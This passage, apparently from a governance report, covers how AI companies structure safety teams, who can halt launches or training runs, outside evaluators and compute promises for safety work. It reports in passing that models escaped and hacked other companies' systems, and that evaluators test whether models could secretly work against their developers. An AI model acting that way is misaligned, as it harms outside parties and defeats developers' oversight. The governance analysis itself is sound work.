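Google had made the opposite argument two years earlier. In April 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that responsible-AI teams from the company's research division would move into DeepMind to be closer to the engineers who build the models. It is unclear whether the same people moved both times. But if being near the model builders was worth a reorganisation in 2024, Google now has to replace that advantage, for example by guaranteeing the teams a date for receiving each checkpoint.

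DeepMind also has alignment researchers, who study how to make models reliably do what people intend. In an August 2024 post, Rohin Shah and two colleagues described a safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. One part trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. Another worked on the risks of AGI and included a frontier safety group that developed and ran tests for dangerous capabilities.

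The press accounts of the 2026 move mention only the responsibility team, so the alignment researchers have probably stayed in DeepMind. If so, two groups in different parts of the company may now be testing Gemini for severe risks. They will need to decide who runs which test and whose result counts if they disagree.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has at least three relevant groups. Safeguards deals with harm from models in use. Alignment researchers study whether models have learned to deceive or to pursue goals of their own. The Frontier Red Team tests how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

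Jan Leike joined Anthropic from OpenAI in May 2024 to lead alignment work. TechCrunch, citing an unnamed source, reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Later that year, Anthropic made Kaplan the officer responsible for its safety framework. For some time, then, alignment at Anthropic appears to have reported to a science executive, much as safety at OpenAI now does. The arrangement attracted less attention at Anthropic because the company set the work up that way rather than taking it from someone else. In March 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, led by its co-founder Jack Clark, and placed the Frontier Red Team there alongside researchers who study AI's effects on society and the economy. Like Google's responsibility team, the red team is therefore organisationally closer to public policy than to model training.

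Microsoft relies more on central rules. Its Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, writes company policy and advises on sensitive uses, while product divisions have their own people to apply the policy. A council under the president and the chief technology officer oversees the work. The AI red team, founded in 2018, attacks several divisions' products, and by January 2025 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

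Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the policy to particular products. In March 2023, Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that Microsoft had since laid off those who remained. An executive told the team that October that the company wanted to put more of this work into individual product teams. That is an argument for embedding, but cutting a post from a central team doesn't automatically create one in a product team, so the lead should ask which product team will receive the post, and from what date.

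In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its central Responsible AI team, moving most of its members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks of new product features. Product teams would answer a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated ones. Automation removes the wait for a reviewer, but it makes the product team's own answers the main evidence about its product.

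Less is publicly known about safety teams at xAI, the developer of Grok, than at the other large AI companies. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In January 2026, CNN reported that three people had recently left its already small safety team, including the head of product safety. The following month, a former employee told The Verge that safety at xAI was "a dead org". Musk answered such criticism by arguing that safety was everyone's job and not a department's. If he meant this literally, xAI would have the most fully embedded safety arrangement of any large AI company, but nobody's performance review would depend on safety.

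### The companies side by side

The entries for Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on older or more limited evidence than those for OpenAI. Where a reporting line has a year beside it, the company may have changed it since then.

| Company | Who safety staff report to | Central | Embedded or close to model teams | Latest major change described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, then Mia Glaese, then the chief research officer | Safety Systems; leads for cyber, for biological and chemical risk, and for self-improvement | The whole safety organisation now sits under research | July 2026: merger with research. Press also reports the end of Preparedness that month, which OpenAI denies |
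| Google | Responsibility team: global affairs. Alignment researchers: DeepMind (2024) | Responsibility team of about 90 | Gemini safety training and alignment research | September 2026 (planned): responsibility team leaves DeepMind |
| Anthropic | Alignment: chief science officer (2024). Frontier Red Team: Jack Clark. Safeguards: not public | Safeguards; Frontier Red Team | Safeguards advises the fine-tuning teams | March 2026: Frontier Red Team joins the Anthropic Institute |
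| Microsoft | A council under the president and the chief technology officer oversees the work | Office of Responsible AI; AI red team | Responsible-AI staff in product divisions | March 2023: end of the Ethics and Society team |
| Meta | Generative AI and infrastructure groups (2023) | Risk review of new features, increasingly automated | Former members of the Responsible AI team | 2025: plan to automate most risk reviews |
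| xAI | Not public | A small safety team, of uncertain size since early 2026 | Safety as part of everyone's job, according to Musk | Early 2026: departures from the safety team |

Large AI companies commonly have separate reporting lines for different kinds of safety work. At Anthropic, and probably at Google, alignment researchers work for the people who make models, while some severe-risk testers report elsewhere. This is close to the division supported by the arguments about access and candour. OpenAI has gone furthest in bringing training, testing and safeguards under one research executive, so it depends most on that executive's willingness to pass on bad news.

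### What reorganisation costs

The most visible cost is the loss of people who know why things are done as they are. Heidecke, Achiam and David Robinson, who left OpenAI this autumn, had worked there for about 17 years between them. Robinson had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A successor can read all 12 reports, but they won't show which tests nearly didn't finish in time, or which team always sent its results late. (Kommersant calls Robinson the head of safety, which was Jain's job, so readers should be careful about inferring the structure of a company from the titles in its press coverage.)

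A safety team also loses outside contacts when people leave. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Tomek Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an independent group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in the autumn, in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information. Whoever was right, someone else at OpenAI has to learn what he and METR had agreed.

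Reorganisation doesn't explain all the departures, however. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the safety leaders alongside a chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the company's second-in-command, who all left within about a month. One source described the exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, and the second-in-command left for health reasons. Because so many executives also left other departments, the safety departures are weak evidence that the July merger drove those leaders out. They are better evidence of lost experience, since a company loses a safety leader's knowledge whatever her reason for leaving.

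Unclear ownership is harder to see from outside. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" when those models were found to have escaped and hacked other companies' systems. A reorganisation takes up managers' attention for weeks, while people wait to learn who will write their reviews. A temporary manager, as Jain was in July, may hesitate to start an argument that her permanent successor will have to finish. By August, OpenAI's spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", which suggests that the uncertainty about her role didn't last long.

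Repeated reorganisations also discourage people from investing in a team. A researcher who has seen OpenAI close Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment has reason to choose a project she can finish before the next reorganisation. OpenAI gave Superalignment a four-year problem, and few people will take on another problem of that length if they expect their team to last only a year.

### What closer integration may bring

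There is much less public evidence for the benefits. Chen and Pichai both predicted that safety staff would do better near the model builders, but neither has published a before-and-after measurement. They may still have been right, since resignations are easy to count but journalists have no incident to report when a safety specialist persuades a researcher early on to change the training data.

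OpenAI's conduct since the merger offers some indirect evidence. The News reports that by early October 2026 the company had shelved its latest model over safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. So a safety organisation under the chief research officer could still produce results that stopped a release, or at least did not prevent others from acting on them. But these decisions followed an attack that was already public, and OpenAI would have been under pressure to act however its safety teams were arranged. An unwelcome result on a model that nobody outside the company is watching would be a better test.

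Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI under the earlier structures and through the merger, thought launches still came too quickly for people to take enough care. In the memo, Chen had given the same pace as the reason for merging the teams. Changing who reports to whom can help people keep up with a schedule, but it won't slow the schedule unless someone in the new chain of command wants to slow it.

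A company could measure whether integration works without publishing anything sensitive. For each model, it would record how many days before the planned release the safety team first received a checkpoint, how many findings led to a change in training rather than a filter, and how long the repairs took. If the team receives checkpoints earlier after a merger but the share of findings that change training stays the same, its access has improved but its influence has not.

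### Handing over safety work when a team changes

Most technical leads can't prevent a reorganisation ordered from above, but they can limit the damage. Before the old team breaks up, its lead should list every recurring test, who runs it, who will run it next and the checkpoint on which it last ran. A second list should cover findings that haven't been fixed, with the promised date of each fix. A third, which people tend to forget, should explain decisions that look odd from outside, such as the decision to stop trusting a certain score.

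Suppose the invented health company breaks up its central safety team and moves the four specialists to different product teams. The asthma test stays in the old team's folder. Each specialist knows it exists and assumes that the colleague now working on the chatbot will run it, but that colleague joined last month and thinks of it as the red team's test. Post-training brings back the old fault in the next checkpoint, and the dashboard shows no failure because no one ran the test.

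To prevent this, the old lead shouldn't count a test as handed over until its new owner has run it once and got a believable result. This takes longer than sending a document, but it lets the new owner discover missing passwords, and scripts that work only on a departed colleague's computer, while the old lead can still answer questions.

The new managers should then take two or three past incidents and ask who would deal with each of them now. OpenAI's subject leads, for example, could ask who would have received the first alarm in the Hugging Face attack, who could have stopped the test, and who would have told the other leads. Two people who claim the same task can settle it in a conversation, but any task that nobody claims needs an owner before the next training run starts.

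Some signs of a poor handover appear within weeks. A finding may change owners twice in a month, or the safety team may answer a question only by saying who used to handle it. New staff may also propose a project that an earlier team has already finished. If the number of reported faults drops sharply just after a reorganisation, the lead should check that the tests are still running before treating the drop as an improvement.

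## Deciding who can stop a launch or a training run

A launch can go ahead even after a safety specialist in the right team has run the right test and shown the result to everyone concerned, if none of them has the authority to stop it. That authority is a decision right, meaning the recognised power to approve, delay or stop something. A company can list everyone who attends its launch review without deciding what each of them may do there.

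Five powers are worth distinguishing. The power to advise lets someone give an opinion that the decider has to hear. The power to require a test lets someone insist on evidence before the decision. The power to delay lets someone hold up a launch or training run, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The power to approve means that a launch can't happen until a named person says yes. The power to overrule lets someone else reverse that person's answer.

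People in a meeting can easily mistake advice for approval. Suppose the invented health company holds a one-hour review before releasing its chatbot. The red team lead describes the dangerous asthma answers, and a safeguards engineer admits the filter misses some of them. The policy specialist says the answers break the company's rule on emergencies, and a lawyer suggests a clearer warning on the first screen. The product manager writes this down, thanks everyone and promises to watch the conversations closely after release.

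The chatbot launches on time. The red team lead assumed the policy specialist could have stopped it, and the policy specialist took the red team's silence at the end as consent. The product manager did nothing dishonest. She had a launch date, and nobody with the authority to change it had done so. The minutes will show that she consulted four specialists, but she never asked any of them a question they could have answered with no.

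Giving every reviewer a veto could hold up many safe launches. If each of six reviewers wrongly blocked one safe launch in ten, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them would block a given safe launch would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Product teams would soon respond by inviting fewer reviewers.

There is a better case for requiring two approvals. If each approver misses 30% of dangerous faults, two independent approvers would both miss only 9%. But approvers usually read the same test report, so they will tend to miss the same faults, and the true figure will be between 9% and 30%. A company can let many people advise, but it should let only a few delay a launch and one or two approve it.

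### One dangerous model under three frameworks

The large companies set out some of the powers to stop a launch or a training run over severe risks in their safety frameworks. An example of such a risk is a new model that tests suggest could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff put the results of automated tests on a model into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study, or decide whether the model has crossed the danger threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or propose different conditions.

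All the advisory group's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. So the group can call for tests but can't block a release by itself. It also has to try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may discourage it from recommending a long delay. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

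OpenAI keeps the reports and a record of the group's decision and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, also requires staff to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. Any company could do the same, so that whoever inherits the model knows when to reopen the decision.

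OpenAI has a stricter rule for models at Critical, its highest danger level. It must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Mia Glaese said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

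The rule's weakness is that OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt. The rule did not stop Astra from reaching customers that month, though OpenAI had paused some training over the summer and later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

At Anthropic, internal experts would describe the weapons risk in a Risk Report, and colleagues would look for flaws in it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

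Normally, the board and the trust hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. But the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Any company in a race can make that argument, so requiring approval from people further from the race is sensible. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

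Timing is another difficulty, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and many launches will fall between them. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A lead who wants to stop a smaller launch would probably have to directly persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant training and release decisions.

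The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before Google releases a model that has reached what Google calls a critical capability level. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a governance body has to find it adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including a DeepMind council on AGI safety and a wider Google council on trust and compliance. Neither version explained what would happen if two councils disagreed.

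| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company governance bodies |
| Who hears complaints | Staff who handle the company's process for raising concerns | The officer, another executive or a board member | No public procedure in the framework |
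| What goes on record | Both reports, the group's decision and its reasons | Risk Report, internal criticism, the decision | Safety case |

None of the three companies describes a real way to appeal a decision. Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to him. A board member receives complaints about the officer. These channels are for reporting broken rules, so a specialist who thinks the executives followed every step but still reached the wrong answer has no breach to report.

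### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, removed that commitment. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since the first version.

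Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The remaining commitment is narrower. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' protections, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety. Anthropic (2026) later added, in the version log on its website, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

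Chris Painter of METR told Time in February 2026 that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed limits, the danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Another problem is that every other company can use the collective action argument too. If they all do, none of them will pause, and each will have a respectable reason for continuing.

The dispute depends on whether one company's pause would change what its rivals do. If they ignored it, Anthropic is right that stopping would mostly give up influence. But a public pause might push regulators or rivals to act, and a company that has ruled one out in advance won't learn whether it would. Anthropic has since paused some work, so dropping the promise didn't mean it would never stop.

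The change shifts power from the people who run the tests to two executives. Under the old rule, an engineer who showed that a required safeguard didn't exist could point out that the model had to wait. Now her finding goes into an assessment in which the executives weigh risks against benefits. The old rule didn't guarantee a delay, since the company could rewrite the policy, as it did, but a rewrite takes a visible decision by the board. The executives can give a missing safeguard less weight without anyone outside the company noticing.

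### Owners, checkers and auditors

Banks have long used the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk across a company. Managers whose work creates a risk are responsible for controlling it. Separate risk and compliance staff advise those managers and check what they do. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI developers in a 2022 paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. In his version, the heads of research and product are responsible for the risks. He argued that the model could expose risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee the executives. There is little evidence that it does so in practice. Its critics point out that banks had all three groups before the 2008 financial crisis, and that when there are several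 layers of checks, each group can assume that another has done the work.

The model still helps show who is checking their own work. At the invented health company, the safeguards engineer who built the four-day filter has "safety" in his job description, but he owns part of the risk and shouldn't decide whether the filter is good enough. That decision belongs to the specialist who judges results before each release. An auditor would ask whether the asthma test ran on the final checkpoint and whether that specialist had ever held back a release. A company too small for an auditor could ask a board member or an outside firm to review the records of a few launches each year.

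The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes this division a commitment. Its safety and security chapter sets out four roles. A board committee or independent body oversees how the company handles severe risks. Executives such as the head of research or product own the risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work, and somebody such as the head of internal audit reports to the overseers on whether that work is adequate. Companies that sign also have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

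Under the Code, the executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the Code. Since July 2026, Glaese's job has combined research with safety. The company can still comply by giving the monitoring role to somebody else, but that person will need to receive test results without waiting for Glaese's department.

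### Outside evaluators arrive

Auditors who work for the company can still hesitate to criticise it. Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers, but most of the new outside checks are voluntary. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

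Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that nobody can enforce in court. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

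The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

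Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies had already set up a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that might lose a larger contract with a company has a reason to soften its criticism. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

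Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

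OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less access than Altman promised in September, because they get only what each assessment needs.

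Apollo's terms also affect what it could report about decision rights. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but documents are more likely to show that a launch went ahead than that a manager talked someone out of delaying it. Evaluators usually hear about that kind of persuasion in conversation.

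Staff also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Before evaluators arrive, a technical lead can reduce uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may share and the name of someone who will answer questions the same day.

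None of the reported terms lets an evaluator delay or approve a launch. Evaluators can advise and, within limits, publish. Publication may change a company's behaviour if managers know a report is coming, but Apollo's assessment lasts months, while a launch decision may take an afternoon. Anthropic's policy provides for a narrower outside review roughly once a year, in which reviewers check whether the company followed its own main procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

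### Decision rights for the health chatbot

The invented health company can fit its decision rights on one page. The release assessor in the table is the safety specialist who judges the results before each release. The medical director is a doctor whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. All the time limits are illustrative.

| Power | Who holds it | Who steps in if they are absent | What happens when time runs out |
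|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a launch | Red team, policy specialist, post-training lead, safeguards engineer | A colleague each of them has named | The review goes ahead, and the record shows whose advice is missing |
| Require a test | Release assessor | Another safety specialist | The launch waits for the result |
| Delay a launch by up to five working days | Release assessor or technical lead | Their named deputies | The medical director must decide; until then, the launch stays on hold |
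| Approve a launch | Medical director | A second doctor, named in advance | No launch |
| Overrule the medical director | Chief executive | A board member, named in advance | The medical director's decision stands |
| Pause a training run or switch off the chatbot | Engineer on duty | Next engineer on the rota | After 30 minutes without an answer to a serious alarm, the system pauses automatically |
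| Restart after a pause | Technical lead and release assessor together | Their named deputies | The pause continues |

Suppose the launch is due on Thursday. On Monday the release assessor requires the red team to repeat its 40 asthma conversations with the filter switched on. The red team can't finish before Friday, so the launch waits. The product manager can ask the chief executive to step in, but the chief executive may overrule a doctor's refusal only in writing, with his reasons, and has to tell the board the same day. He can also turn an approval into a refusal just by sending a message.

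The medical director is on a long flight when the results arrive on Friday, so her deputy decides. If nobody can reach the deputy either, the chatbot stays unreleased over the weekend and the product manager calls the hospitals. The product manager must not make the decision just because she is the most senior person still online.

If silence means no, the medical director can block a launch by ignoring her email, without ever giving a reason. So once the evidence is complete, she should have to give everyone a written answer within two working days. If she misses that deadline, the chief executive has to find out why, but the launch stays on hold.

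Once the chatbot is running, however, it will go on answering patients unless somebody acts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI introduced that year for activity already under way. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. They don't first have to prove that the model is dangerous, which could take days. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools.

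The health company's version needs more care, because a patient may be in the middle of a conversation when the chatbot stops. The engineers should prepare a fixed message that tells users how to reach emergency services, and test it before launch. They should also count false alarms, because an engineer who has paused the chatbot several times unnecessarily will hesitate to do it again, and colleagues may start asking him to wait longer.

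Each decision needs a short record of who made it, the evidence she saw, and any advice she rejected and why. Following OpenAI's example, the record should also list what would reopen the decision. For the asthma answer, that might be a single report of a patient who waited because of the chatbot's advice, or a new checkpoint that nobody has run the test on.

A table like this can stop affecting decisions while it is still posted on the wall. One sign is that approvals arrive minutes before each launch, after the hospitals have already told their patients. Another is that the chief executive has overruled several refusals but never an approval. The technical lead can also ask each person from the last review, separately, who could have stopped that launch. If they name different people, or each names someone other than themselves, the lead should settle the answer before the next review.

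## Securing people, computing power and credit for safety work

The release assessor at the invented health company can insist that the red team repeat its 40 asthma conversations. But if every machine is in use training the next model, or the one engineer who understands the test has moved to the billing assistant, she can only delay the launch and take the blame. A lead has to secure staff, computing power and some reward for this work, usually from managers who would rather devote all three to features.

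### What 161 studies found about resources

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* provides the widest evidence on how companies fund this work. Its nine authors, five of them at Microsoft Research, looked for peer-reviewed studies published since 2018, working between October 2024 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Most of the 161 studies they kept relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops.

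More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Specialists often have to work within a product team's own budget and timetable, so they test only superficially. Some practitioners said their colleagues avoided the field and chose work with better resources.

More than 120 studies also report that people doing the work lack expertise or training. In one from 2022, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting data on sex, which often fails because other data, such as job titles, can reveal a person's sex. More computing power won't help a team that doesn't know which test to run, so a lead may need to ask for a statistician or a doctor before asking for computing time.

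Companies have made progress, particularly since 2023. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, or had done so only after a public scandal. Later studies more often describe established procedures, dedicated posts and teams that adapt open-source testing tools to their own products. At some companies, documenting model evaluations well now counts towards staff's performance measures, which has kept people doing this laborious work. Practitioners still report that responsible AI has far fewer staff than core development.

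These figures count studies, so they don't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect safety. The researchers mostly interviewed people who do responsible-AI work, and specialists in almost any field will say it needs more money. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, and most examined older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI. The review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different.

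To find out whether any arrangement reduces harm, someone would have to compare similar products made under different arrangements and record what happened to their users. Until someone does, a lead who copies a practice from this research is relying on practitioners' opinions of what helped.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues looked more closely at how the shortage arises. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 had worked on responsible AI and four were machine-learning staff in other areas. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The interviews may therefore leave out people with the worst experiences, although people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

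Launch pressure was the first obstacle they described. Product managers controlled time and money, and ethics staff who wanted to relabel a faulty dataset sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for it from its own project budget. A former engineer said sometimes no vice president would defend a team that got in the way of a launch.

The next obstacle was the demand for metrics. Companies made decisions using a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and expected ethics staff to produce figures too. One intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept favouring engagement. Engineers who received fairness tools asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

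Frequent reorganisation made both problems worse. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on people they knew to get things done, and a reorganisation could suddenly end those relationships. The researchers also contacted ten product managers from their own networks. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that such a team can easily lose touch with the people who control its resources.

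When a company has no procedure for raising a problem, the person who raises it takes the risk alone. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, without protection or enough seniority. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups often felt this pressure most. The study is about ethics staff. Someone who tests models for cyber risks may have more support, but she can still lose a promotion to a colleague who shipped something.

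### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A public promise from the top of a company ought to protect a team from much of this. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

The words "to date" limit the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it bought later. "Over the next four years" could mean 20% each year or 20% in total. The South China Morning Post paraphrased the promise as a fifth of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include computers it had yet to buy.

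The wording of the promise makes a large difference. For example, a company might have 100 machines in the year it makes the promise, then 200, 350 and 500 over the next three years. A machine-year is one machine running for one year.

| What "20%" means | Machines in year 1 | Machines in year 4 | Share of the fleet in year 4 | Machine-years over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 100 | 20% | 230 |
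| 20% of the original fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 4% | 80 |
| 5% of the original fleet, every year | 5 | 5 | 1% | 20 |
| 1% of the original fleet for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 3.4% | 20 |

If the team's yearly allocation stays at 20% of the original fleet, its share drops to 4% once the fleet has grown fivefold, even though it loses no machines. Its share of the computing power would probably drop further, since newer machines tend to be faster.

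One of about six anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned which version of its promise OpenAI meant. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the sources said that the team's allocation never came close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

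The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, the team's computing budget depended on one executive's standing, despite the public promise. According to a summary by Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware.

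OpenAI maintains that it kept its commitment to provide computing power for safety work. In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked whether it would honour that commitment. *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, described it as 20% of the company's "computing resources". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to honour it "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, Altman wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post carried by NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

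In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman's version. However, it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Altman's version covers both, so OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway toward the promise.

The version of the promise that delays most of the computing power until the fourth year is the hardest to enforce. OpenAI closed Superalignment after ten months, and under that version it could have given the team 1% by then without breaking its promise. A lead who negotiates a similar promise should get an amount for the first quarter in writing.

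### Counting safety staff

Outsiders know even less about how many people do this work. Mint's opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

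Glass.ai estimated the number of safety staff by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws). But it probably missed staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but would not provide their own. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 people, said safety was part of all its key teams.

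Anthropic's objection is reasonable for a company that embeds its safety staff, but it also makes the company's claim impossible to check from outside. Even if Glass.ai had missed half of the safety staff at all four companies, the share would still be below 7%. Nobody knows what the right share is. The count also doesn't show how many of the 373 have the authority to delay a launch.

A lead inside the company can count safety staff more accurately by asking people how they spent the last three months. Forty engineers who each promise a tenth of their time to safety work equal four full-time staff on paper, but they may do none of that work in the month before a launch.

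### Making the business case

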